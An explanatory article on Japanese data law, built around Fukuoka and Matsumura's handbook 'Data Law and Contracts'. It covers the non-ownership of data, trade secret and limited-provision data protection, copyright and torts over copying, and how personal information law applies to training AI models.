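# "Data Law and Contracts" (データの法律と契約) by Shinnosuke Fukuoka and Hidetoshi Matsumura

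## The book and its starting point that data cannot be owned

*データの法律と契約* (*Data Law and Contracts*) is a Japanese handbook on the law of data. Shinnosuke Fukuoka and Hidetoshi Matsumura, lawyers at the Tokyo firm Nishimura & Asahi, wrote it for practitioners, and Shojihomu published it in January 2019. It addresses who may use the data that companies collect, buy, share or pool, and who can stop others from using it. No single Japanese statute answers this. Nobody owns data under Japanese law, several statutes protect or restrict particular kinds of it, and companies settle much of the rest by contract. The same rules apply to training data, which developers use to fit machine-learning models.

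Fukuoka described the book's plan that same month in a newsletter, *日本におけるデータ法の体系* ("The system of data law in Japan"), which gives a short overview of the field and refers readers to the book for detail. The book first covers the theory and legal framework of data, points to watch in contracts, and strategy for data businesses. It then explains the laws a company needs to know when it acquires or trades data or builds a data platform, and how to use data in a new business. It also covers the 2018 amendments to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act and the Copyright Act, and includes model contracts and model terms of use.

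The first edition has 432 pages and the second, published in December 2021, has 565, according to Japan's National Diet Library. There appears to be no third edition, so the book does not cover changes in Japanese law since the end of 2021. In October 2019, between the two editions, Fukuoka and Matsumura published a 222-page companion volume of forms and commentary for data transactions, *データ トリヒキ ノ ケイヤク ジツム*, which their firm lists in English as *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice*.

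The firm's page on the handbook, which gives the English title as *Data Contract Law (Second Edition)*, lists Fukuoka as a member of the AI and Data Contract Guidelines Review Committee. That committee was behind the non-binding contract guidelines that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued in 2018 and revised in 2019 (the "METI Guidelines"). Fukuoka's account and the ministry's agree on most of what follows, but they are not two independent opinions because he served on the committee.

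The book appears to have no published reviews, and only one citation has surfaced so far. Takakuni Yamane, a law professor at Doshisha University, cites page 11 of the first edition in *ビッグデータの保護をめぐる法政策上の課題* (2020), an article on how Europe and the United States protect big data. The citation is for a diagram of how companies create, process and analyse data, not for a legal argument. Lawyers can use a handbook every day without anyone citing it, so the scarcity of citations is weak evidence about the book's use, but it gives no grounds for calling the book influential either.

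### Free use as the default

Fukuoka's newsletter maps data law starting from the rule that anyone may use data in any way. Exceptions arise where a statute gives somebody control, as the Copyright Act does for creative works. Fukuoka sorts data into nine categories according to the law that applies to it. Eight of them can overlap, and the remaining one, "general data", covers everything outside those eight. Fukuoka's examples of general data are traffic counts and sensor readings of temperature and humidity.

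Fukuoka treats contract separately because the parties write the rules themselves. Typically, one company gives data to another under a confidentiality agreement, and the recipient must handle the data as agreed. Fukuoka (2019), in *An overview of Japanese law regarding data*, the English version of the newsletter, adds that the parties can also set the penalties for a breach. However, a contract generally binds only the parties who made it, and some clauses are void even if the parties agreed to them, such as unfair clauses in standard terms under the revised Civil Code.

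A data holder (whoever has lawful access to data and controls its use in practice) must rely on statute against anyone with whom it has no contract. The Unfair Competition Prevention Act (UCPA) prohibits specified wrongful ways of acquiring, using and disclosing trade secrets and, since July 2019, certain bulk data that a business supplies to selected recipients. Fukuoka stresses that the Act protects information against wrongful access but creates no property right in it.

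Copyright creates an exclusive right, but only in creative expression. Legislators had novels and music in mind, and a plain record of facts usually doesn't qualify, however much work went into collecting it. A database can qualify as a whole if its maker showed creativity in selecting or systematically arranging the information. But METI thinks it will often be hard to find creativity in the output of sensors and cameras or in logs of smartphone use, and doubts that cleaning or analysing such data will often turn it into a protected database. Protection still depends on the individual item, and a landscape photograph that a user takes on a phone and uploads through an app may well be a copyright work. Patents cover inventions, so they protect data only in rare cases, for instance where the data counts as a program and meets the other conditions for a patent.

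Two more categories protect the holder more narrowly. Tort law may compensate the holder for some copying of data, though lawyers dispute how far this protection extends. Criminal law and the statute against unauthorised computer access punish people who break into systems to reach data.

The remaining three mostly restrict the holder. Rules on personal information limit the purposes for which a business may use data about individuals and often require consent before it passes the data on. The statutes governing banks, telecommunications carriers, doctors and lawyers impose duties of confidentiality on them.

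Fukuoka describes several ways competition law applies to data. Rivals who exchange price data may be running a cartel, and a company that uses a superior bargaining position to extract data from a trading partner may break the Antimonopoly Act. Whether a platform breaks the Act merely by keeping a large amount of data to itself was unsettled when Fukuoka wrote. METI, following a study group of Japan's competition authority, starts instead from the premise that gathering and using data generally promotes competition, and that legal intervention is justified only when a company does so by improper means or in a way that shuts others out. One of its examples is competitors who pool data and can work out from it what each of them will sell next, in what quantity and at what price.

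Since the categories overlap, the default covers less data than it seems to. A hospital's archive of scans could fall into four of them at once, as personal data, information covered by a doctor's duty of confidentiality, a trade secret, and the subject of a contract with the company that analyses the scans. Fukuoka does not estimate how much commercial data remains as general data. The obvious candidates are physical measurements from machines, weather stations and roads, where no individual is identifiable and nobody has kept the data secret.

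Every company may use whatever part of that remaining data others leave open, and others may use what it leaves open. If a firm runs roadside sensors and posts its traffic counts online with no terms of use, a competitor may download them and use them to build a forecasting product or train a model, without owing the firm anything. The firm cannot object on the ground that the counts were expensive to collect. Fukuoka says plainly in the English version that the person who generates general data has no rights to assert over it, whatever the method of collection or the intended use.

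The rule that data cannot be owned is softened in practice because only people with access to data can use it. A firm that keeps its traffic counts on a closed server has no right to them that it could enforce against everyone, but a competitor without access cannot use them. Fukuoka concludes that a business should sort its data by the law that applies to each part, and design its dealings accordingly, before it uses the data or gives others access to it.

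### Why data is not property

Free use is the default because property law does not cover data. Under Article 206 of the Civil Code, ownership is a right over a thing, and Article 85 limits "things" to tangible objects, which excludes data. METI concludes that nobody can own data, possess it in the legal sense, or hold a security interest in it of the kind the Code provides for things. Owning a memory stick does not in itself make someone the owner of the files on it.

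The lawyer Kazuhiro Iwatani (2019) explains in *データ・ＡＩに関する契約と改正不正競争防止法* that the owner of a tangible thing can demand it back from anyone who holds it without permission, and can demand that people stop interfering with it or not interfere in future. The owner needs no contract to do this and need not show that anyone acted intentionally or carelessly. A data holder has no such claims. Iwatani sees two ways to make up for this. The holder can keep people out by technical means and with the help of laws against wrongful access. If the holder has to let people in, it can bind them by a contract that identifies the recipient and the data and states what the recipient may do.

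Hidenari Ko (2024), in *個人データ取引の規律を基礎づけるいくつかの視点について*, a presentation to a government expert panel on consumer law, gives two reasons for the rule that data cannot be owned. First, many people can use the same data at once without using it up, so an exclusive right would greatly restrict everyone else's freedom. Second, a physical object has visible edges that show other people in advance how far the owner's right extends, and data does not. For example, an engineer who has a table of temperatures cannot tell from the numbers whether somebody else claims them.

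Businesses nonetheless often speak of "data ownership" and write it into contracts. The phrase has no legal definition in Japan. METI takes it to mean, in most cases, either the factual position of someone who has lawful access to data and controls its use, or a contractual claim to use the data in agreed ways. A clause saying that "ownership of the data belongs to Company A" therefore gives Company A a claim against the other party to the contract, but not against a third party who later obtains a copy. METI also sees no uniform test for which party should have that contractual position, because the parties' contributions to making the data and its importance to each business vary so much between industries.

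In *Protection of Raw Data under Japanese Law*, Tsuyoshi Sueyoshi, a practising lawyer, describes "ownership of data" as a combination of contractual rights, any patents or copyrights, the interests that special statutes protect by forbidding certain conduct, and whatever tort law adds. Some unstructured data has none of these and so has no legal protection. Sueyoshi distinguishes two approaches that legislators use. The property approach gives the person who creates something a right that they can transfer and enforce by injunction, a court order to stop. The conduct approach, which the UCPA follows, forbids certain acts and gives remedies to whoever was duly managing the information, without relying on the idea of an owner.

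### Attribution without ownership

Ko, an associate professor at Osaka University, accepts that data has no owner but doubts that this settles the matter. Ko distinguishes ownership from attribution (帰属), the legal idea that something belongs to a particular person's sphere. On Ko's account, attributing a thing to someone means supposing that this person can enjoy its benefits exclusively. Attribution is less than ownership because it need not include the owner's power to reclaim the thing from anyone who has it. So one could, at least in principle, deny that a company owns its data and still hold that the benefit of the data belongs to the company.

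Ko concedes that even this weaker idea fits data poorly. Several people may have access to the same data at once, and many may have contributed to it before anyone collected, processed and analysed it. But the UCPA gives injunctions and damages to a particular person, and Ko asks why it would do so unless it treated some benefit as that person's. On this reading, the Act both polices bad conduct and attributes a benefit to the holder, though only in certain situations, because protection depends in each case on the holder's relationship to the data and the other party's conduct.

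Many people can use data at once, but Ko replies that information becomes scarce and valuable when somebody restricts access to it. Ko quotes the copyright scholar Nobuhiro Nakayama, who argued in 1997 that information begins to take on the character of a good when one person has de facto exclusive use of it. Ko sees a continuous spectrum between information open to everyone and information under one person's sole control.

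Ko points out a weakness in the argument. Lawyers may object to using one notion of attribution for sale, trust and tort, because each raises a different question. The argument also largely leaves out personal data. Ko thinks that a single item of information about a person usually belongs exclusively to nobody, and that treating it as property would be hard to reconcile with freedom of expression. Someone who hands over personal data consents to its use and partly opens up a personal interest, but this interest does not pass to the recipient.

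If Ko is right about the rest, the clearest practical gain would be in trusts. A trust works only if the trustee holds the assets in name but they count as part of the trust fund when debts are paid, so that the trustee's own creditors cannot take them. Data that belongs to no one fits that structure badly. With attribution, several manufacturers could place machine data with a trustee and expect it to stay in the trust if the trustee became insolvent. The drafters of the Trust Act already accepted that an asset need not be an established, named right, provided that it has monetary value and can be separated from the settlor's other property. Data would be difficult to separate, since a manufacturer that keeps a copy has not clearly parted with anything.

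The effect on sales would be smaller. The Civil Code defines a sale as the transfer of a property right for money, and scholars have long disagreed over whether this covers assets that are not rights, such as business secrets or a firm's relations with its customers. If a data holder has something to transfer, the rules on sale apply directly and fill gaps in a badly drafted data contract, for instance when the data turns out to be incomplete. But Article 559 already extends those rules to other contracts for value as far as their nature allows, so a court could often reach the same result without Ko's theory.

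Ko would let courts consider tort compensation for some data that the UCPA does not cover, where creators clearly need the incentive, but does not expect this to widen protection by much. Attribution would also not give the firm with the open traffic counts a claim against the competitor who downloaded them. Protection would still depend on what the holder had done to control the data and how the other party had obtained it.

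## Legal protection against people with no contract

A data holder can invoke the UCPA, copyright or general tort law against someone who copies its data and has no contract with it. The UCPA is usually the best of these for commercial data, because it does not require creativity and it lets a court order that person to stop.

### Trade secrets

The UCPA defines a trade secret as technical or business information that is useful for business, that the holder manages as a secret, and that is not publicly known. Data that customers pay for normally counts as useful, so secrecy is the harder requirement to meet. METI's contract guidelines, *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン 1.1版* (2019), give the example of a log of a machine tool's coordinates over time. The log shows how the tool moves, so it may be a trade secret if the manufacturer keeps that information secret.

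A holder who meets the three requirements can seek an injunction and damages, and prosecutors can bring charges. In *不正競争防止法における限定提供データの保護と情報の管理* (2022), METI lists the maximum penalties for an individual as ten years in prison and a fine of ¥20 million (¥30 million if the case involves use abroad).

Data is hard to keep secret when it is itself the product. Fukuoka warns that a company which supplies data to many customers may lose trade secret protection, because the data may no longer be secret or unknown to the public. According to Iwatani, a research consortium of a few named companies can keep its experimental data a trade secret if each member must guard it as carefully as its own secrets. But a database open to anyone who pays a fee will probably not qualify, even if the operator issues passwords and forbids members to pass the data on, because the operator wants to be sure of payment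 and does not mind who learns the contents once they have paid.

### Limited-provision data

The legislature created a second category for data of this kind in 2018. According to METI's *限定提供データについて* (2021), a government committee on intellectual property had concluded in March 2017 that a property-style right to stop others from using data was not desirable for the time being. The committee recommended new rules against unfair conduct instead. The resulting provisions cover "limited-provision data", which METI explains in a non-binding guideline, *限定提供データに関する指針* (revised 2024).

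The holder must supply the data to selected recipients as part of its business. Everyone who pays a membership fee counts as a selected recipient, however many they are. The holder need not have started supplying the data, provided that it intends to. For example, a company meets this element if it has announced on its website that sales will begin next month.

The data must also have accumulated electronically in a substantial amount, though there is no numerical threshold. METI assesses whether accumulation has given the data value, considering its price, its possible uses, and the labour, time and money that went into it. The same test applies to whatever part an outsider takes. If a company holds mobile phone locations for the whole country and sells extracts by district, the extract for one district of Tokyo can qualify by itself. Someone who takes many portions, each too small to qualify,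 may still be liable for them as a whole.

Access controls must show outsiders that the data is for selected recipients only. Passwords, fingerprint checks and dedicated lines do this. Copy protection alone is not enough, so a DVD that anyone can view but nobody can copy falls outside the category. Data on an unprotected computer in a locked room that people also use for other work falls outside it too. METI looks at the controls that apply when the holder supplies the data, and lax handling inside the company does not automatically defeat the claim.

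Finally, the data must be technical or business information that is not a trade secret. METI counts training datasets and trained models as technical information, so a model that a developer supplies to subscribers could be limited-provision data.

The rule separating limited-provision data from trade secrets changed after the second edition of Fukuoka and Matsumura's handbook. The Act originally excluded all data "managed as secret" from protection as limited-provision data, and a 2023 amendment replaced those words with "trade secrets", as METI noted in *「限定提供データに関する指針」の改訂ポイント* (2023). Under the old wording, neither protection covered a table of vehicle specifications that one company kept strictly secret while another firm sold the same table on disc. The table was not a trade secret, because the public could obtain it, and it was not limited-provision data, because the company managed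 it as a secret. Since 1 April 2024, such a table can qualify as limited-provision data if it meets the other elements. The two kinds of protection still never apply to the same data, but METI encourages companies to manage data with both in mind.

#### What the Act forbids

The Act prohibits anyone from acquiring limited-provision data by theft, fraud, duress or other wrongful means, and from using or disclosing data acquired in that way. The rules are less strict for people who received the data lawfully, and an ordinary breach of contract by them is not unfair competition. Disclosing the data is unfair competition if they do it to make a wrongful gain or to harm the holder. Using the data is unfair competition only if they have such a purpose and also breach a duty to look after the data on the holder's behalf.

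Data is often passed on several times. A later recipient who knows of the earlier wrongdoing when acquiring the data is prohibited from acquiring, using or disclosing it. One who learns of it afterwards may continue to use the data, and to disclose it within the terms of the original purchase. Recipients have no duty to investigate where the data came from, and gross negligence does not count as knowledge, although it does for trade secrets. METI thinks a warning letter with clear supporting evidence will give a recipient the necessary knowledge, but one containing only an accusation normally will not.

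An exception applies to data identical to information that is openly available free of charge. Government statistics are a clear example, and they still count as identical if someone re-sorts them by size. A website that anyone can read counts as free even if it earns money from advertising or asks users to credit the source. A consortium does not count as free if its members must contribute their own data, because that contribution is a form of compensation. If only part of a dataset is openly available, the exception covers only that part.

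Claimants can seek injunctions and damages, and the Act helps them by presuming the amount of damage in some circumstances. Misusing limited-provision data carries no criminal penalties because, according to METI, there have been few cases so far and the threat of prosecution could deter businesses from legitimate uses.

### A stolen password and a trained model

Suppose a firm sells traffic counts to subscribers, who each have a password. An outsider steals one of the passwords, copies several years of counts and trains a model on them to forecast congestion.

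The counts are probably not a trade secret if anyone who pays can subscribe, but they appear to be limited-provision data. The subscribers are selected recipients, a password controls access, and several years of counts have a value that a few readings would not. Traffic counts are also technical or business information. The outsider's best defence on this point would be that a public authority publishes the same counts for free, but this defence would cover only the counts that match.

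The outsider's conduct also falls within the Act. METI lists obtaining data with a password taken without permission as an example of wrongful means. Copying the counts is acquisition. Having the password alone is not, but the firm could seek an injunction at that stage if copying was likely to follow. Preparing a training dataset from the counts and training the model are both "use". The firm can therefore claim damages for what the outsider has done and seek an order against further training, and it may be able to have the stored copy deleted. The outsider may also face prosecution under the statute against unauthorised computer access, which Iwatani says carries a maximum penalty of three years in prison or a fine of ¥1 million.

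The law is harder to apply to the finished model. According to METI, using or transferring a trained model is not unfair competition once the model has become something different from the original data. If the model contains the data, or something substantially the same, using the model still counts as using the data. METI gives no technical test for distinguishing the two cases. A model that only forecasts congestion would probably be different from the counts, but one that had memorised the table and could output it on request might not be.

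The firm could also rely on Article 3 of the Act, which allows a claimant seeking an injunction to request the destruction of things that the infringing act produced. It could argue that this covers the model, because unlawful training produced it. The outsider would reply that the Act provides for destruction as a means of stopping or preventing infringement, and that destroying a model which anyone may lawfully use would not stop or prevent any. METI quotes the article in its guideline but does not apply it to models, so the point seems open.

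Trade secret status would have given the firm more protection. Iwatani points out that the UCPA can also forbid the sale of products made by misusing a trade secret, including sales by people who knew of the misuse when they bought the products or were grossly negligent in not noticing it. The UCPA has no equivalent rule for limited-provision data. The firm therefore has little legal recourse against a customer who buys the forecasting model without the counts, even if the customer knows about the stolen password.

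### Copyright and machine learning

Copyright would protect the firm against copying whether or not it had used passwords, but a plain record of traffic lacks the creativity that copyright requires. The firm could claim copyright only in the database as a whole, and a table of every count from every sensor, sorted by road and time, leaves little room for creative selection or arrangement. An editor who chose particular roads and devised an original way of classifying them would have a better case, although copyright still would not stop others from taking individual counts.

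When training data contains copyrighted works, such as photographs or articles, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act often allows developers to copy them without permission. The present version, adopted in 2018, permits any use of a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example and applies to commercial developers as well as researchers. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and how the developer uses it.

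The main official interpretation of Article 30-4 is *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), a non-binding paper by a subcommittee of the government's Council for Cultural Affairs. The subcommittee considers that the article covers ordinary training but not training intended to make a model reproduce the creative expression in particular works, because enjoyment is then one of the purposes. Its standard example of unreasonable harm is copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis, since this undercuts the owner's market. It would also deny the exception to some developers who bypass passwords or blocks on AI crawlers, where the facts suggest that the site's owner plans to sell its contents as such a database.

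If the traffic firm did have copyright in its database, the outsider's case would be close to the subcommittee's standard example, because the firm sells the counts to people who analyse them. Even then, the firm might not be able to have the model destroyed, because the subcommittee thinks a trained model is usually not a copy of the works used to train it. A model that frequently generates close imitations of those works may be a copy.

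Article 30-4 is an exception to copyright and does not cancel a claim under the UCPA. However, METI accepts that a purpose the Copyright Act recognises as legitimate can prevent an acquisition from being "wrongful". This does not help someone who breaks another law to get the data, such as the statute on unauthorised access, so it would not excuse the stolen password. Whether a contract can forbid training that Article 30-4 allows is a separate question.

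### Copying as a tort

A firm that left its counts unprotected has no claim under the UCPA and probably no copyright claim. Its last resort is Article 709 of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for intentionally or negligently infringing another's rights or legally protected interests.

Fukuoka's newsletter mentions an unnamed judgment that awarded damages for the outright copying of a database. This is almost certainly the Tsubasa System case, which METI cites for the same point. According to Iwatani, the claimant had spent more than ¥500 million on a database of over 100,000 vehicle records, and spent about ¥40 million a year maintaining it. A competitor copied part of the database and sold a similar system. The Tokyo District Court found no copyright in the database because the selection and arrangement of the records were not creative. But in an interim judgment of 25 May 2001,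 it held that the competitor had committed a tort by interfering with fair and free business activity. The claimant recovered about ¥56 million in lost profits.

The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win on 8 December 2011. A Japanese broadcaster had shown 2 minutes and 8 seconds of a North Korean film more than two hours long, in a news item about conditions in that country. The film had no copyright protection in Japan. The Court held that using an unprotected work is not a tort unless there are special circumstances, such as harm to a legally protected interest other than the interest in exploiting the work. It also found that the broadcast plainly had not interfered with the claimant's business in a way that went beyond free competition.

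Ko sets out two readings of the judgment. On the narrow reading, copying is a tort only if it harms an interest different from those that copyright law governs. On the wider reading, such harm is only one example of special circumstances, and courts may recognise others. Ko gives a reason to apply the wider reading to data. The legislators who wrote the patent and copyright statutes did not foresee an economy built on data, so their silence does not show that they meant to leave data unprotected. The 2018 amendment to the UCPA weakens this argument, because the legislature then considered data specifically and protected only some of it.

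Lower courts have mostly rejected claims since 2011. The lawyer Takayuki Matsuo lists more than twenty failed claims in *バンドスコア事件* (2025), a commentary on a case about band scores. In one, which involved a database for travel agents, the Tokyo District Court held in 2014 that the owner's interest in the database, on which it had spent money and labour, was the same interest that copyright law governs. Matsuo concludes that a claimant must prove more than that a competitor took advantage of its work or pursued the same customers.

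#### Recent successes

In the case that prompted Matsuo's commentary, however, the plaintiff won. A publisher employed people to listen to recordings and write down every instrument's part, and sold the resulting scores with the permission of the songs' copyright owners. A website copied the scores, offered them free and earned money from advertising. The publisher had no copyright in the scores. It lost in the Tokyo District Court in 2021 because the judges were not satisfied that the website had copied them, but the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision on 19 June 2024. The High Court compared the scores and found copying. It then held that there were special circumstances, because transcription takes rare skill and a great deal of time, and publishers would stop doing it if anyone could copy the results. It also found that the website had taken the publisher's customers with intent to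 harm. The court estimated the publisher's lost profits at about ¥1.54 billion but awarded only a tenth of that, plus legal costs, for a total of about ¥169 million.

Matsuo reports that another commentator, Naoki Koizumi, sees this as a clear departure from earlier decisions. Matsuo is less sure, because earlier courts would also have found a tort if convinced that the defendant meant to harm the claimant and had competed unfairly. Matsuo mainly criticizes the High Court for not asking whether the publisher could have protected its scores as limited-provision data. If courts award damages regardless, companies have less reason to meet the conditions the legislature set.

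Two disputes about shogi, a Japanese board game similar to chess, raise this issue. In the first, a YouTuber watched a company's paid broadcasts and showed each move on another board almost immediately, without using the company's pictures or sound. The Osaka District Court regarded the moves as published facts that people are in principle free to use, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025). The Osaka High Court disagreed in January 2025. It found that the videos drew away paying viewers and could endanger the tournaments their fees support, and that the YouTuber had knowingly caused this loss. In May 2025, the Tokyo District Court ordered another YouTuber to compensate newspaper companies for reproducing all the moves of a title match on the day it was played.

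The Tokyo District Court had gone further on 31 March 2025, in a case that Matsuo discusses in *カラオケデータ事件* (2026). An employee of a karaoke company copied 189,657 music files, which had cost about ¥66,000 each to make, and used some of them to create around 52 tracks for a social network. The court awarded ¥2.16 million, after deducting 20 per cent because the company had managed the files carelessly. It did not mention the 2011 judgment or require proof of intent to harm. Matsuo objects that the company could probably have had protection for the files as limited-provision data if it had managed them properly. The case also gives weak support for claims against outsiders, because the defendant worked for the company and had broken its rules on copying.

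These decisions make a tort claim over data more realistic than it was when Fukuoka wrote in 2019. *スポーツデータへのフリーライドに対する不法行為成立の可能性* (2025), by lawyers at Fukuoka's firm, considers whether the band score ruling could help sports organisers against spectators who send match data out of the venue during play. But none of the successful claims was about training a model. In the band score and shogi cases, the defendant gave the public much the same thing that the claimant was selling. A developer whose forecasting service replaces the traffic firm's own product would be in a similar position, but one who used the counts to train a model for an unrelated market would not.

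Tort law also offers little help in stopping the use of a model. The Civil Code's normal remedy for a tort is money, so Fukuoka considers an injunction difficult to obtain. Matsuo thinks a company might obtain one where further harm is imminent, by relying on its right to carry on its business undisturbed. In 2008 the Tokyo High Court used that right to stop a policyholder from repeatedly telephoning an insurer's staff. Matsuo thinks it might also have supported an injunction in the karaoke case if the employee had still held the remaining files and seemed about to release them. A developer who quietly runs a finished model disturbs the data holder's business much less directly.

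## Personal information law and the use of data for training

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general statute on information about identifiable people. Unlike the laws on copying, it can restrict how a data holder uses its own data, even if the holder collected the data lawfully and keeps it secret. Both restrictions in Fukuoka's newsletter apply to training data. The holder may use personal data only for the stated purpose and needs consent before passing it to a third party. In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, relaxed the consent rule for some AI development, but the change has not yet taken effect.

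Suppose a supermarket chain runs a loyalty scheme. It records what each member buys, when and where, under a member number. A separate file links the numbers to names and addresses. Some shops also have a pharmacy counter. The chain wants its own staff, and later an outside developer, to train a model that forecasts demand, and it wants to license the model to others.

### What counts as personal information

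The APPI has several overlapping categories, and the rules for training depend on which of them the records fall into.

| Term | Meaning | The chain's records |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information (Article 2(1)) | Information about a living individual that identifies them, alone or when easily matched with other information, or that contains certain codes, such as a passport number | Purchases under a member number that the chain can look up |
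| Personal data (Article 16(3)) | Personal information in a searchable database | The purchase database |
| Sensitive information (Article 2(3)) | Personal information about race, creed, medical history, criminal record and similar matters | Prescriptions from the pharmacy counter |
| Pseudonymised information (Article 2(5)) | Information processed so that it identifies nobody unless someone matches it with other information | Purchase histories without names or member numbers |
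| Anonymised information (Article 2(6)) | Information processed so that it identifies nobody and nobody can restore the original | Purchase histories with age bands and districts, and without unusual purchases |

Deleting the names is therefore not enough to take the records outside the Act, because the chain can still match the numbers to its membership file. The record of a cash purchase made without a loyalty card would normally fall outside the Act.

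Ordinary purchases are not sensitive information, even if someone could infer something sensitive from them. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the Act, gives the purchase of a religious book as an example in its guidelines. In 2026, both houses of the Diet asked the government to keep studying rules on profiling that infers people's beliefs from what they buy or browse. For now, the government relies on Article 19's general ban on improper use and on rules against discrimination in particular sectors.

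### Collection and in-house training

The chain doesn't need consent to collect ordinary purchase records, but it must specify its purpose for using them as far as possible (Article 17) and either tell members that purpose or publish it (Article 21). It does need consent to collect prescription records, subject to listed exceptions (Article 20(2)).

Article 18 requires consent for any use beyond what the specified purpose needs. If the chain told members that it would analyse purchases to plan its stock, its own staff can train the forecasting model without asking for consent. If it told them only that it would award points, it has four possible ways to avoid asking.

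A business that collected personal information to award points may later want to use it to train a model that forecasts demand. Article 17(2) of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets the business change its stated purpose, but only to one reasonably related to the original, and forecasting demand may be too remote from awarding points. The business can also argue that it needs no new purpose. The Personal Information Protection Commission advises in its Q&A on the Act that a business need not list producing statistics as a purpose, and the same reasoning arguably covers training a model that retains no information about individuals.

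Pseudonymising the records is safer. Article 41 lets a business use pseudonymised information for any new purpose that it publishes. But the chain may not re-identify members or use the information to contact them, and it generally may not give the information to third parties. The chain can use anonymised information for any purpose and share it without consent if it meets the Commission's processing standards and publishes what kinds of information the data contains (Articles 43 and 44). But anonymising the records may remove details that the model needs, such as rare combinations of purchases.

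### Handing the records to a developer

Article 27(1) requires consent before the chain gives personal data to a third party. The Commission judges whether data is personal from the provider's side, so if the chain can still identify people in the data, it needs consent even if the developer cannot identify anyone.

Article 27(2) makes an exception for a business that notifies the Commission and lets people opt out, but this does not cover sensitive information. Article 27(5)(iii) makes another for joint use by a defined group, if the business has announced the group's members, the data and the purposes in advance. This suits companies in the same corporate group.

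An outside developer usually receives the data through outsourcing under Article 27(5)(i). Because it handles the data on the chain's behalf, it does not count as a third party, but the chain must supervise it (Article 25). Even when the work is outsourced, Article 28 requires consent to provide the data to a developer abroad, unless the Commission has recognised that country's protection as equivalent or the developer itself maintains an equivalent system.

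Outsourcing covers only the work that the chain has given the developer. In *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026) lists uses outside this scope, including improving the developer's own product, training a general model or one for another client, analysing several clients' records together, and merging the records into the developer's database. So the developer may train the chain's forecasting model and deliver it, but it may not keep the records to build a product for rival supermarkets, even if the contract calls this "service improvement".

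At present the law enforces this limit mainly through the chain's duty to supervise. The 2026 amendment adds Article 30-3, which directly forbids the developer to handle the data beyond what the outsourced work needs, unless a law requires it or there is an emergency. The Commission's secretariat explains in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026) that some contractors had been using clients' data for their own purposes. A contractor that only follows instructions mechanically, for instance by typing in records, will be exempt from most of the Act's other duties. Watanabe doubts that a generative AI service qualifies for this exemption if its operator uses customers' inputs to improve the model. The amendment has no transitional rule for existing outsourcing contracts, so long-running ones will need review before it takes effect.

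### Releasing the trained model

The developer may be willing to return the records if it can keep the model. Whether the APPI restricts keeping the model depends on whether the model is personal information. According to the Commission's Q&A, learned parameters are not personal information as long as they no longer correspond to specific individuals. The secretariat's 2026 paper applies the same test to AI models under the amendment.

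A model that has learned how weather and price affect ice cream sales should pass this test easily. A language model that can reproduce a named member's shopping history probably would not, and licensing it could amount to giving personal data to every licensee. The test covers only the model. If the chain later uses the model to score individual members, those scores are personal information.

An expert witness challenged this approach before lawmakers in 2026, saying that training a foundation model is not anonymisation. The hearing also covered attacks that recover training data or reveal whether it included a particular person's record. The government replied that the risk is extremely low because the amendment requires developers to generalise the data even further than anonymised information. It also accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely erased someone's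 information. It plans no advance review or compulsory outside audit, and a developer that took reasonable precautions will not automatically be in breach if an attack succeeds.

The government's reply works well for a table of average sales. It is weaker for a large model because it depends on the assumption that training removes the link to individuals, which the witness disputed. The upper house asked the government to take account of the risk that models identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

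### The Commission's warnings on generative AI

In an alert of 2 June 2023, *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について*, the Commission warned businesses that they may break the law if they enter personal data into a generative AI service without consent and the provider uses it for anything other than producing the answer. It said they should check in particular that the provider does not use the data for machine learning. An employee of the chain who pastes members' records into a chatbot could therefore put the chain in breach without anyone having decided to train a model.

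The day before, the Commission had issued guidance under Article 147 to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform*, by the law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2023), says the Commission told OpenAI not to collect sensitive information for machine learning without consent. If OpenAI collected such information anyway, it was to delete it or make it unidentifiable before turning the material into a training dataset. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Commission had not confirmed any specific violation.

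The guidance shows how hard the consent rule is to follow when a developer collects text from the open web. Masahiro Kurita, in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, warns that a duty to find the sensitive items, identify the people concerned and obtain their prior consent could make development prohibitively expensive. Frequent requests for detailed consent may also make consent a formality.

### The 2026 amendment

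The Diet passed the amendment on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56. It removes the need for consent for "the preparation of statistics, etc." (統計作成等). The new Article 2(13) defines this as producing information about the trends or properties of a large body of information as a whole, by extracting information about its elements and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing that information. The result must not be information about individuals, and the Commission's rules must list the activity as carrying little risk to people's rights.

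The government confirmed that the definition includes some AI development. Watanabe thinks that pre-training on large amounts of data can qualify, but that a system that scores individual job applicants generally cannot. The government also excludes individual scoring and personalised advertising.

The amendment creates two main permissions:

- Article 30-2(1) lets a business collect sensitive information without consent if the information is already public.
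- Article 30-2(5) lets a business give personal data to a third party without consent if the recipient will use it only for statistical work.

The first will allow much of the web data collection that the Commission warned OpenAI about in 2023. The second also covers information that isn't public, which can include unpublished medical records with the patients' names.

For the supermarket chain, Article 30-2(5) offers an alternative to outsourcing. The developer could train its own general forecasting model on the purchase records, which Article 30-3 would forbid if it held the records as a contractor. Both companies would have to publish their names and a description of the work, and agree in writing that the transfer is for that purpose alone. The developer could not use the data for anything else and generally could not pass it on. According to the secretariat's paper, it would also need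 systems to prevent misuse, stop anyone from restoring the original data, and delete data it no longer needs. The chain would have to remove high-risk data that the work does not require, unless this is technically difficult.

Several chains could supply data to the same developer. One reason the secretariat gives for the exception is the growing demand for analysis across companies. But Watanabe expects linking one person's records across several services to remain hard to justify, so it is unclear how far the developer could match shoppers who belong to more than one scheme.

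The amendment also introduces a financial penalty based on the gain from a violation. The penalty can apply to a business that sells or misuses data obtained under the exception if more than 1,000 people are affected, the harm is not minor and the business failed to take proper care. The government told the Diet that a provider that simply accepts what the recipient says about its plans has not taken proper care.

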